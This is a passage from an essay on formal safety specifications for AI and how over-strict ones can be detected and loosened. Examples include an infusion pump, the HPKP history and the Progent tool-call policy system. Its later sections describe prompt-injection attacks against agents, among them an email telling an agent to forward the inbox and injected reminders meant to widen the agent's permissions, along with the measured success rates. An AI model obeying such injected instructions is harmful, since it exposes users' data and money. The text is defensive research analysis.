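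A site that still had a pinned key could loosen the restriction by sending the browser a new list. But if it had lost its pinned keys, or had pinned the wrong ones, the connection failed and the browser could not receive the correction. Even if the owner fixed the server at once, earlier visitors might still be unable to connect. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) warned that a wrong key could make a site unusable until the pin expired.

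Choosing the right keys was hard because the choice depended partly on things the site owner did not control. A site could pin a certificate authority's key instead of its own, but, as Entrust pointed out, browser makers sometimes stopped trusting an authority. If a site had pinned only that authority's key, the browser would require a certificate that used the pinned key and also came from an authority it still trusted. No certificate could meet both requirements, just as no dose could fall within both of the dose ranges that do not overlap.

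An attacker could also use pinning against a site by briefly impersonating it with a false certificate and sending visitors' browsers a list of the attacker's own keys. Once the real owner regained control, those browsers would reject the genuine site, even if the owner had never used pinning. The SSL Store's *Google Deprecates Support for HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* reproduces the reasons given by Chrome's developers, who counted this among the risks but knew of no confirmed or rumoured case.

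SecurityWeek reported that only 375 of the million most popular websites used pinning in August 2016. Google had championed it, but in October 2017 a Google engineer announced a plan to drop it from Chrome (Palmer, 2017, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*). Chrome removed it in January 2019. That November, Keeler announced that Mozilla would also remove it from Firefox because it had "proved to be too dangerous to use" (Keeler, 2019, *intent to unship*).

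Google recommended replacing pinning with Expect-CT, a feature that had browsers check that a site's certificate appeared in public logs. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* called it safer, partly because site owners had more flexibility to recover from configuration errors. Pinning protected against false certificates, but browser makers gave it up because mistakes were so hard to reverse. Every pin did eventually expire, whereas a mistaken tightening of an AI system's specification would last indefinitely unless the designers had provided an end date or some other way to undo it.

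### Can people write adequate specifications?

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough specification for the dangers that matter most. They often discuss DNA synthesis, which Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a possible application. The idea is to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit for a given machine and any requested sequence. The critics answer that somebody would have to define harm and model what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show its full effects.

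Behaviour that works through people's minds seems even harder to specify. One critic asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Another complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of frontier AI to argue that it is needed.

Supporters reply that a safety specification can define conditions the system must never enter in a particular setting, with a wide margin around them, without capturing everything people value. The world model only needs to allow for a range of outcomes that includes the real one, rather than predict exactly what will happen. On this view, a DNA machine could refuse any sequence it cannot show to be harmless, without simulating the whole body.

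They also suggest proving something less demanding when a system has both an advanced controller and a simpler backup that engineers already trust. The verifier then only has to show that the advanced controller never puts the system in a state from which the backup couldn't return it to safety. It may need to check only a couple of steps ahead, because the backup can take over as soon as the next step looks too risky. Engineers therefore don't have to specify everything the advanced controller should do.

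Supporters add that other approaches to AI safety also have to turn people's intentions into instructions, and that a written specification at least lets outsiders inspect the result. Narrower AI tools could help by searching the specification for contradictions and surprising consequences.

The reply is convincing for devices like the pump, where doctors can measure the effects of a dose and engineers can state a range. It is weaker for persuasion or new viruses, where it is unclear how to describe the forbidden conditions. The proposed backup controller also works only if a safe state exists and engineers can recognise it. A pump whose range has become wrong may have no safe state within its specification.

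Wide margins also cause problems, because they deliberately make a specification too strict. A limit based on what biologists can currently prove would block many harmless sequences, including some that vaccine researchers need. Supporters accept that specifications need revision, and they want tools that let people edit them together and keep track of versions. But a tightening-only rule would prevent any revision that loosens a specification, so the machine would keep rejecting a family of sequences even after biologists established that it was harmless.

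## How can a faulty specification be found and weakened no more than necessary?

Harm can reveal that a specification is too loose, but the most direct evidence that one is too strict is usually missing. The system never takes the forbidden action, so nobody sees that it would have been harmless. Logical checks can still find some faults, and algorithms can calculate the smallest loosening that removes a conflict. But the smallest loosening isn't always the safest, and sometimes the system needs repair rather than the specification.

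### Forbidden actions leave no evidence

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the original version, in which a worker at a packaging plant has to learn to recognise rotten apples by their appearance. The worker considers one apple at a time and finds out whether it is good only by tasting it. If the worker wrongly believes that spotted apples are rotten, they throw every spotted apple away and never discover the mistake. Likewise, if a specification limits the pump to 10 units an hour, the hospital never sees what happens at 12.

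*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) works out how many mistakes such a learner must expect in the worst case if it also chooses which apple to judge next. Eating a bad apple and rejecting a good one each count as one mistake. If some rule in a known class sorts all n apples correctly, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n, depending on the class. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 apples would mean at most about 9 mistakes in the logarithmic case and about 100 in the square-root case. The logarithmic case does not arise when an adversary chooses the order of the apples, so control over the order can help. The pump's owners have some of this control, since they can study rates just above 10 before 14.

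But a learner can do this well only by eating some apples that may be bad. In one standard method, which *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains, the learner tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise have left alone. In that work, a taste means asking an expert an extra question, so a wasted one does little harm. For a safety specification, the same method would mean carrying out forbidden actions at random. The theory also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which makes no sense if one wastes an apple and the other is a fatal overdose.

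Courts have a similar difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates only how likely people are to offend if a judge thought them safe enough to release. This estimate is a poor guide to the people the judge detained. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle for AI systems that advise or replace human decision-makers, where the data for evaluating the new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

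Differences between judges offer a partial remedy. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses studies that rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their later behavior is evidence about the people strict judges detain. This works only if some decision-makers allow what others forbid. If every hospital's pump has the same 10-unit limit, there are no larger doses to compare. But if one hospital's limit is 12, and patients end up there largely by chance, its records can show what happens at doses the other hospitals' pumps block.

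Each tightening also cuts off new evidence that could show it was a mistake. Once the updater lowers the pump's limit from 10 to 8, the hospital stops collecting data on patients who receive 9. It still has its earlier records for 9, but it has never had any for 12. So if the owners keep their old records, they will usually have better evidence for reversing a tightening than for loosening the specification beyond its baseline.

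### Logs, shadow runs and simulation

Engineers can make up for some of the missing evidence without carrying out the forbidden action, most easily by logging blocked requests. A pump with a built-in verifier can record every request for more than 10 units, along with the patient's condition and what happened after the refusal. The log shows how often the limit blocks a request and which patients it affects. If patients do badly after refusals, that is evidence that refusing does harm, but not that 12 units would have been safe.

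A log also omits requests that nobody makes. If engineers proved before deployment that the controller never exceeds 10, it never requests more, and the log stays empty even if many patients need 12. People who have learned that the system will refuse them may also stop asking. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that a specification is right, and a full log may come from a faulty controller or from somebody who wants the limit raised.

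A shadow run can fill part of this gap. Engineers give a second controller the same sensor readings but a looser specification, leave it disconnected from the pump, and record what it would have done. This reveals cases in which a less restricted controller would choose 12 units, even if the certified controller never outputs that dose. The comparison becomes less reliable after the two controllers first disagree. If the shadow controller would have given 12 units at nine o'clock and the patient received 10, it bases its later choices on readings from a patient who received 10, and nobody observes the effects of 12.

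Simulation can continue from that point, but its result depends on the world model. If the model was fitted to treatments between 2 and 10 units, its prediction for 12 is an extrapolation. The simulation may also repeat the error it is supposed to detect. If doctors set the limit at 10 because they thought the body clears the drug more slowly than it does, and engineers put the same estimate into the model, the simulated patients will be poisoned at 12 and the limit will look correct. Simulation is more informative when the model is based on separate evidence, such as laboratory measurements.

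Of these sources, only a supervised trial would supply the missing observation itself. A few patients would receive 12 units while a doctor watched, and the number needed would depend on how rare the feared harm is. But even a small trial loosens the specification, so a tightening-only rule would forbid the pump from taking part. The hospital could still learn something from treatments that nurses give by hand, because the pump's specification doesn't cover those.

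### Finding requirements that conflict

Some faults can be found without evidence about patients, because a computer can prove that the requirements cannot all hold together. The first check is whether the specification is realisable, meaning that some controller could meet it whatever its environment does. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) explains this as a game in which the system and its environment take turns. The system chooses outputs, the environment chooses inputs, and the system wins if it never violates the specification. The specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that always wins.

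Their example is an arbiter, a program that decides when two processes may use a shared resource. It has three requirements:

1. If the first process asks for access, the arbiter eventually grants it.
2. If the second process asks for access, the arbiter eventually grants it.
3. While an external signal is off, the arbiter grants access to nobody.

The arbiter can meet these three requirements if the signal stays on, so they do not contradict one another. But the environment can make the first process ask once and then keep the signal off forever. The arbiter must then break either the first requirement or the third, so the specification is unrealisable. The environment's winning plan, called a counterstrategy, explains the failure, but for a large specification it may be too complicated for a person to follow.

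The next step is to find an unrealisable core, a part of the specification that no system could meet even if everything else were removed. A core is minimal if removing any one requirement makes the rest of the core realisable. The arbiter's specification has two minimal cores, one containing requirements 1 and 3 and the other containing requirements 2 and 3. Weakening only requirement 1 resolves the first conflict but leaves the second.

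Another way to make the arbiter realisable is to add an assumption that the signal will keep coming on. Kress-Gazit and Torfah warn that this may not be realistic. Adding the assumption also loosens the specification, because the arbiter then has no obligations if the signal stays off. Many automatic repair tools add assumptions of this kind. A meta-specification that let anyone add text but not delete it would allow their repairs.

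Engineers can also run a vacuity check, which looks for parts of a requirement that don't affect whether the system meets it. Suppose the pump must sound an alarm whenever its rate exceeds 10 units, and a separate requirement keeps the rate at or below 10. Any controller that stays within the limit then meets the alarm requirement, even if it has no alarm. To detect this, the engineers replace "sound an alarm" with something impossible and run the verifier again. If the controller still passes, the alarm did not affect the first result. Usually this means a requirement protects less than its authors thought. Here it may also mean the limit is too strict, because whoever wrote the alarm requirement seems to have expected rates above 10.

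Conflicts between numerical limits need a different method, because the physics of the system matters as well as the logic. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed one for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead:

1. Their software turns the requirements and a model of the system's motion into a list of mathematical constraints, and a solver searches for control actions that satisfy them all.
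2. If there are none, the solver returns an "irreducibly inconsistent" set. These constraints cannot all hold, but they could if any one of them were removed.
3. The software traces each of these constraints back to the part of the specification it came from.
4. It lets the limits in those parts move, each by an amount called a slack, and looks for the smallest slacks that remove the conflict.
5. If no slacks are enough, it searches for further conflicting constraints and tries again.

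The software never relaxes the constraints that describe the system's motion, because the physics can't be changed. The user can also protect particular requirements or give them more weight. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if some change to the numbers or time intervals makes the problem solvable, the method will find such a change.

In the first example, two cars approach an intersection from different directions, and software controls one of them. The specification forbids both cars from being inside a one-metre-wide box around the crossing point at the same time. It also requires the controlled car to accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared. The other car accelerates at 2, and no permitted acceleration prevents both cars from being in the box at the same time. The method correctly identifies the collision and acceleration requirements as the source of the conflict, but its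 choice of which to weaken is less reassuring.

### When a consistent specification forbids the wrong thing

None of these checks would find the most serious error in the pump's specification. If the right range is 12 to 14 units and the specification requires 2 to 10, many controllers can still meet the specification, it contains no unrealisable core, and every part of it may matter. The checks miss the error because they compare the requirements with one another and with the world model, not with what the patient needs.

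Kress-Gazit and Torfah say that nobody can formally define when an overly permissive specification is complete, because this depends on what the user intended. The same is true of specifications that forbid too much. Even when the checks find a conflict, they don't show which side is mistaken. For the heavy patient with failing kidneys, both dose requirements belong to the core, and only medical knowledge can show which should be weakened.

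The owners need examples from outside the specification to find a consistent mistake. If experienced doctors agree that a particular treatment reaching 12 units was right, a specification that rejects it is too strict. The tests of machine-written specifications for programming problems used this method.

The owners need such examples to come from treatments that the current specification did not constrain. Treatments that the pump delivered under that specification all stayed between 2 and 10, so even a thousand of them would not show that a limit is too low. Records from before the hospital installed the pump are more useful, as are treatments that doctors chose without knowing the pump's limits. It makes sense to collect these examples before the system takes over the work, because there may be few new ones afterwards.

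### What counts as the smallest loosening?

Owners who know that their specification is too strict will usually want to loosen it as little as possible. To find the smallest loosening, an algorithm needs a definition of a loosening and a way to measure its size. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) provides both for robots that plan routes.

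An automaton represents the robot's task as a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries conditions, such as "in area 3 and not in area 2", and the robot can follow an arrow only when its conditions hold. A relaxation keeps the same states, start and goals and only deletes conditions from arrows, so it still accepts every behaviour that the original automaton accepts. The distance between a relaxation and the original is the number of deleted conditions, and the aim is to find the closest relaxation that the robot can carry out.

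The definition excludes some loosenings, such as changing "in area 3 and not in area 2" to "in area 3 and not in area 2, or in area 5". This change also permits more, but Kim and colleagues argue that it adds a consideration the user never mentioned, and that dropping one of the user's own conditions stays closer to what the user wanted.

Kim and colleagues prove that finding the closest relaxation is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check that a proposed relaxation works and count its deletions, but no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. A specification with 40 deletable conditions has 2⁴⁰ combinations of deletions, about a trillion. Their faster method, based on a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network, found the best answer in most of their tests. But they also show that it sometimes misses the best answer, and that in general its answer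 can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor. For a large specification, then, an approver may have to accept a loosening that works without knowing whether a smaller one would also work.

Counting changes to the text has another weakness, which is that a tiny edit can have a huge effect. Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, note that adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a formula. Their tool, AuRUS, therefore measures similarity in two ways. Syntactic similarity depends on how many parts of the formula the old and new versions share. Semantic similarity depends on how many behaviours they share. If #S is the number of behaviours up to some length that the old specification S permits, and S′ is the new specification, then

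semantic similarity = ½ × ( #(S and S′) / #S + #(S and S′) / #S′ ).

A score of 1 means the two permit the same behaviours up to that length, and 0 means they have none in common. In the pump example, if a behaviour is a single setting in whole units, the range 2 to 10 permits nine behaviours.

| New range (units an hour) | Kind of change | Semantic similarity to 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | Loosening | 0.91 |
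| 0 to 10 | Loosening | 0.91 |
| 2 to 8 | Tightening | 0.89 |
| 4 to 12 | Mixed correction | 0.78 |

The score barely differs between a loosening and a tightening. It is also the same for a change that risks an overdose and one that lets the pump stop delivering the drug.

AuRUS makes random changes to an unrealisable specification and keeps the versions that score best on realisability and the two kinds of similarity. Brizzio and colleagues tested it ten times on each of 26 specifications, and it found at least one realisable version every time. It often found hundreds, with an average of 467 for the arbiter. Some were weaker than handwritten repairs and some were stronger. One known repair for the arbiter replaces the third requirement with a rule that the two processes never have access at the same time. This rule permits access while the signal is off, which the original forbade, but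 forbids simultaneous access while the signal is on, which the original permitted. Because a repair can tighten a specification as well as loosen it, owners who only want to loosen theirs would have to check each candidate separately. Brizzio and colleagues say that an expert in the field has to decide which repairs are acceptable.

The counts behind the semantic score are also estimates, because exact counting takes too long for most specifications. For one small formula, the estimate is 108 behaviours of a given length, but the true count is 351. Brizzio and colleagues found that the estimates usually rank formulas in the right order. They are therefore good enough to guide a search, but an approver cannot use them to judge how much a change would permit.

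### A loop that relaxes a time limit

*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower method that can guarantee the smallest loosening. It is for systems that have slowed with age or damage and no longer meet their time limits, such as a lift that must arrive within 30 seconds of a call but now needs 60 because it is running on a weaker backup motor. The algorithm keeps the logical structure of a requirement and changes only one time limit.

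Suppose the pump's monitoring system must answer every alarm within 5 seconds, but can now take up to 8. In the notation of metric temporal logic, the requirement is

□(alarm → ◇[0,5] answered).

The square means "always", and the diamond means "at some point within the interval that follows". The algorithm relaxes the limit in a loop:

1. A program called a model checker searches a model of the system for a run that breaks the requirement. Suppose it finds one in which the answer comes after 6 seconds.
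2. The algorithm steps through that run, finds the first moment at which the requirement would be met, and raises the limit from 5 to 6.
3. The model checker tries again with the new limit and finds a run in which the answer takes 8 seconds, so the algorithm raises the limit to 8.
4. The model checker finds no run that takes longer than 8 seconds. The algorithm stops and returns 8.

No lower limit would work, because the run from the third step breaks a limit of 7. Andrew and colleagues prove that the final limit is never looser than the system's behaviour requires, because each increase is the smallest that allows a run the system can produce. Their software gets several failing runs at once from the model checker and uses the slowest, since otherwise the limit might rise only one unit at a time.

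If the system can get stuck and never answer, no time limit is long enough, and the algorithm reports that no suitable weakening exists. It can establish this in a finite time because model checkers describe an endless run as an opening stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever, and the algorithm has to examine the loop only once. Andrew and colleagues tried the algorithm on a model of a robot that leaves its base to search for food and should be back within 3 time units. It reported that no limit would work, because the modelled robot could switch between looking for food and moving towards it forever. They realised that they had left out the battery. Once they added a rule that sends the robot home when its charge runs low, the algorithm took four rounds to reach a limit of 20.

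The guarantee covers only one kind of change, in which the user chooses a time limit to relax and the algorithm moves the end of the interval but not its start. When only the end moves, any two candidate intervals can be ranked, so there is a smallest one. If both ends could move, there might be several candidates with none contained in another. Andrew and colleagues looked at 419 requirements from eight engineering projects, including a ventilator and a drone, and found that the method could weaken about 30% of them. It doesn't suit requirements that something must always or never happen, because these have no time limit to extend. Many of the prohibitions people want for advanced AI are of this kind.

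### The smallest change may not be the safest

All these methods measure how much a specification changes, but people care about how much more harm the system may do as a result. A small change can allow more harm than a large one.

In the example of the two cars, Ghosh and colleagues' method resolves the conflict by shrinking the box that the cars may not share from 1 by 1 metre to 0.74 by 0.93. The slacks, 0.26 and 0.07, add up to 0.33. Alternatively, the user can keep the whole box and lower the controlled car's minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68, a slack of 0.82, so that it arrives later. The paper calls this solution "suboptimal" by the chosen measure, but it keeps the full protection against collisions and only lets the car accelerate more gently. In the model, the cars don't collide under either repair, but real cars don't follow a model exactly, and the smaller box leaves less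 room for error.

The comparison also depends on the units. The slacks for the box are in metres, while the slack for acceleration is in metres per second squared. If the engineers had measured the box in centimetres, its slacks would have added up to 33, and the same method would have changed the acceleration requirement instead. Weights can correct for this, and the user can forbid any change to the box. But in both cases a person, not the algorithm, decides which requirement matters more for safety.

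Sometimes several loosenings are equally small. For the heavy patient with failing kidneys, lowering the minimum dose from 5 units to 4 and raising the maximum from 4 to 5 are both changes of one unit. We can't choose between them by size, even though the first may leave the patient undertreated and the second may poison them.

An estimate of risk can also change which of two loosenings counts as smaller. Suppose the hospital can raise the pump's limit to 11 units for everybody, or to 12 units only for patients whose blood tests show that they clear the drug normally. The first change raises the limit by one unit and the second by two. Suppose also that a tenth of patients clear the drug slowly, and that 11 units cause a serious overdose in one in 1,000 of them but only one in 100,000 of the others, while 12 units cause one in 50,000 patients with normal clearance. If every patient received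 the highest permitted rate, the first change would cause about 11 serious overdoses per 100,000 treatments and the second about 2.

It would therefore be better to look for the loosening that permits the legitimate use with the smallest increase in the probability of harm. A verifier can compute that probability, but it needs reliable estimates for behaviours that the specification has always forbidden, which have the least evidence. Where nobody can estimate the risk, an algorithm can still compute how much each candidate changes the specification. This is a reasonable way to narrow down the candidates, but a candidate's small size is not a good reason to approve it.

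A loosening can also be too small. Suppose the limit blocks a patient who needs 12 units. The smallest change that would have helped is to permit that exact sequence of rates for that patient alone, but this would still block the next patient, who needs 12.1. A useful loosening has to address the reason for the mistake as well as the case that exposed it. If the limit was wrong because the hospital switched to a weaker solution, the whole permitted range has to change.

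### Weakening a rule to fit a faulty system

In the alarm example, the algorithm returns a limit of 8 seconds because the monitoring system can meet it, regardless of how long a patient can safely wait. If doctors find that a delay of up to 10 seconds does no harm, the original limit was stricter than necessary, and the owners can safely loosen it to 8. If patients can safely wait only 6 seconds, the limit should be 6, and the system should fail its check until somebody repairs it.

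If the hospital adopted whatever limit the algorithm returned, the verifier would certify the slow system and the hospital would have no reason to repair it. If the system then slowed further, to 12 seconds, the algorithm would return 12. Each loosening would be the smallest possible, but the specification would follow the system's decline instead of limiting it. Comparing each new limit with the baseline of 5 seconds would reveal the decline.

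Andrew and colleagues present their method mainly as a tool for engineers to learn, while still designing a system, how it would cope with damage. In one of their examples, regulations require a ventilator to keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure, but a degraded ventilator may run for only 90. They say engineers need to know exactly how far it falls short. Used this way, the algorithm measures the shortfall, and the requirement stays at 120 minutes until someone with the authority to change it has a medical reason to.

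Other methods leave room for repairing the system instead. Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022), in *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, build robot missions from a library of ready-made components. When the library cannot meet a specification, their software can either loosen the specification or keep it fixed and work out what the missing component would have to do. For the alarm, the second option would produce a description of the part that would bring the delay back down to 5 seconds. A simpler repair is possible in one of Kim and colleagues' examples, where a robot cannot return to its starting area without entering a forbidden one, but only because its speed requires wide safety margins. Relaxing the specification could let the robot cross the forbidden area, whereas slowing it down would let it complete the task under the original specification.

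## Which ways of loosening can a tightening-only system allow?

If a tightening-only rule bound everyone, nobody could raise the pump's limit of 10 units, even after doctors found that patients needed 12. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule only to the AI system and giving someone else an escape hatch, a defined procedure for permitting a forbidden behaviour. The simplest escape hatch is to start again with fresh authority, as when a storage service issues a new macaroon. Other escape hatches work while the system keeps running.

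| Escape hatch | Who triggers it | What it covers | How it ends | What record it leaves | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved expansion | The AI system asks and an approver agrees | The change requested | With the task, or by a later tightening | The request and the decision | The approver accepts an attacker's request |
| Temporary exception | The owner or a regulator | Named cases | On a set date | The exception itself | People renew it until it is permanent |
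| Emergency deviation | The person in charge at the time | Whatever the emergency requires | With the emergency | A report afterwards, sometimes only on request | That person misjudges the emergency |
| Break-glass access | A member of staff | Records normally closed to them | When they leave the record | An entry in a log | Staff use it routinely and nobody can read the whole log |
| Vetted-user access | The provider, after checking the user | A class of requests from that user | When the provider withdraws it | The user's identity and requests | The user misuses it or loses the account to a thief |

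An escape hatch can also be part of the baseline specification. Suppose the pump's original specification permits 12 units whenever two doctors authorise it. Giving 12 units with their authorisation then doesn't break the tightening-only rule, because it loosens nothing. But the rule guarantees less, because the baseline already permits everything that two doctors might authorise. A deceived updater could also delete the clause, since deleting it only tightens the specification, and under a strict tightening-only rule nobody could put it back.

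### Expansions that wait for approval

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed a detailed version of approved expansion for AI agents in *Progent*, and later revised it. Progent controls an agent's tool calls, the structured commands through which it reads email, sends money or posts messages. A policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may give them, and Progent blocks all other calls. The policy serves as the safety specification, and each tool call counts as one behaviour.

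In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
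3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model is fooled and proposes allowing the agent to send email, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

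The legitimate request and the attack both reach the agent as text in an email. The check for expansions cannot distinguish them, but it prevents either from adding a permission silently. Progent also limits the attacker at an earlier step, when a language model decides whether an update might be needed. The model makes this decision without seeing the result of the latest tool call, and receives that result only if it decides to go ahead.

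The owner can set Progent to refuse every policy expansion, accept every expansion, accept those for certain trusted tools, or send them to a person. If it refuses them all, the policy can only tighten during a task. Owners can also write generic policies that stay fixed across all tasks. If a generic policy forbids a tool call, no approved expansion of the task's own policy can allow it. This limit resembles the operator's ceiling in Qin and colleagues' design for agents that learn.

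Progent compares each proposed policy with the current policy, not the initial one. So if the model narrows the policy by mistake, restoring the lost permission needs the same approval as adding a permission the agent never had. Zhang and Zhang's design avoids this by letting authority grow back below a ceiling. Progent also doesn't track the total effect of a series of small approved expansions, but the damage is limited because the next task starts with a new initial policy.

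### How a solver recognises a loosening

Progent needs a reliable way to tell an expansion from a narrowing, since a language model that an attacker has fooled might mislabel either one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) is a subset of A(P), and an expansion otherwise. A mixed correction, which allows some new calls and blocks some that were allowed before, therefore counts as an expansion.

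Shi and colleagues test this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. For each tool, it has to establish that

for all arguments v: Φ′(v) ⇒ Φ(v),

where Φ(v) is true if the old policy allows a call with arguments v, and Φ′(v) is true if the new policy does. A policy allows a call if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

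Suppose the pump's old policy allows rates from 2 to 10 and the new one allows 4 to 12. The solver looks for a rate that the new policy allows but the old one doesn't. It finds one, such as 11, so the change needs approval. If the new range were 4 to 8, the solver would prove that no such rate exists, and the change would take effect at once. The result depends only on the two policies, so an attacker gains nothing by supplying a persuasive reason. A counterexample such as "11 units" could also help the approver by showing something the change would newly allow.

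This comparison is manageable because Progent's rules cover one tool call at a time, but for the same reason it can miss harm that builds up over several calls, such as the bank transfers in Marín and Chaudhary's example.

Specifications in temporal logic can cover whole sequences, but they are much harder to compare. The test is still whether any run satisfies the new specification and breaks the old one. If the time allowed for answering an alarm rises from 5 seconds to 8, a run with an answer after 6 seconds does both, so the new specification allows something the old one forbade. For two long specifications, the usual method is to build an automaton that accepts exactly such runs, then check whether it accepts any. In linear temporal logic, the automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas, so thirty operators could mean about 2³⁰ states, or a billion.

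This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete search for the closest relaxation of a robot's task, and probably harder. Many practical specifications are far easier than the worst case because they consist of short requirements with similar structures. Exact times can make the problem harder. In the general form of metric temporal logic over continuous time, where a specification can require one event to happen exactly 5 seconds after another, no algorithm can settle every comparison.

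Raising the limit on a harm's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is obviously not a tightening. But if the hospital also widens the definition of harm, a computer can't classify the change from the text alone. It also needs the world model to check whether any policy meets the new limit under the new definition but fails the old limit under the old definition.

A loosening can also go undetected because of the world model. Suppose a new version lets the pump exceed 10 units when its two flow sensors disagree, but in the model they never do. A solver that checks only runs that are possible in the model will find no difference between the two versions. A comparison meant to stop attackers should therefore include runs that the model rules out.

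If the solver runs out of time on a comparison, designers can treat the change as a loosening and send it to the approver. This keeps the guarantee but gives people more changes to review, including some that are really tightenings.

Another option is to allow only changes whose direction is obvious. Databricks, a software company, says its Omnigent system gives agents a tool for adding policies but none for removing, editing or disabling them. Any one policy can block an action, even if others allow it. Adding a policy can therefore never loosen the combined rules, and the system doesn't need a solver to confirm this. Omnigent still asks the user to approve each addition. For the pump, an updater could add "at most 8 units" alongside the existing limit of 10, but adding "at most 12" would have no effect.

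### What the tests of Progent found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests in banking, Slack, travel and office work. In the main tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the agent and wrote its policies.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates on, human review of expansions | 0% |

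Most of the improvement came before any expansion or narrowing. Writing a policy from the user's request alone, before the agent had read anything an attacker could alter, cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) supports this with a reanalysis of published AgentDojo runs of a simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. Only 6.5% of attacks succeeded against that defence.

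Approving every expansion could do better than keeping the initial policy because updates also narrow policies. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different results, found that updates cut successful attacks on the banking agent from 9.7% to 2.8%, because some of the initial policies had been too broad. The 1.0% figure therefore combines the benefit of automatic narrowing with any harm from the approved expansions, so it isn't evidence that approving every expansion is safe.

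Such an approver depends on the model that proposes the updates. In the earlier version, Shi and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B write the policies. On Slack tasks, its initial policies stopped every attack, but 35.2% of attacks succeeded once the model could update them. The researchers suggest that weaker models may lack the judgement to recognise malicious instructions, and so allow the tools an attacker needs.

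An attacker can also target the update process. One attack on GPT-4o added a sentence reminding it to update the policy and permit the necessary tools. The added sentence raised the attack's success rate against the banking agent from 2.8% to 12.5%, but only from 2.2% to 4.0% across all four kinds of task. In the revised version, Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks with every expansion approved and report that success rates rose only marginally.

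Progent's 0% figure depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer is a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow money transfers to just anyone and would reject a malicious address proposed for the list of recipients. The result doesn't measure how often real users would recognise these dangers.

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9% in the revised version. In the earlier version, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues thought that even people would struggle to identify the malicious ones without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

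Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a human reviewer would have had little work. The researchers had allowed common read-only tools from the start, which probably reduced the number of requests. An agent with longer or less predictable tasks might need approval more often.

The earlier version also shows that agents complete fewer tasks when their policies cannot change. The table gives the share they completed when nobody was attacking them.

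| Setting in the earlier version | All tasks completed | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| Policy updated during the task | 76.3% | 90.5% |

The Slack agent completed about a third fewer tasks under a fixed policy, because the user's request often didn't indicate which tools the agent would need. Updating the policy recovered most of those tasks. Averaged across all tasks, the drop under a fixed policy was much smaller.

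Progent did less well in a comparison by the developers of a rival system. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks on the developers' own benchmark but kept only 69.2% of the agent's usefulness. On a second benchmark, Progent blocked 88.4% and kept 93.7%. The paper attributes this to the limits of any list of allowed values. If some legitimate tasks and an attack both involve sending something to a person called Lily, a list must either include her and let the attack through or exclude her and break those tasks. An approver who approves "Lily" has the same problem, because the permission doesn't record why the agent may contact her.

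Progent also can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a false review that persuades an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

### Exceptions with a limited scope and an end date

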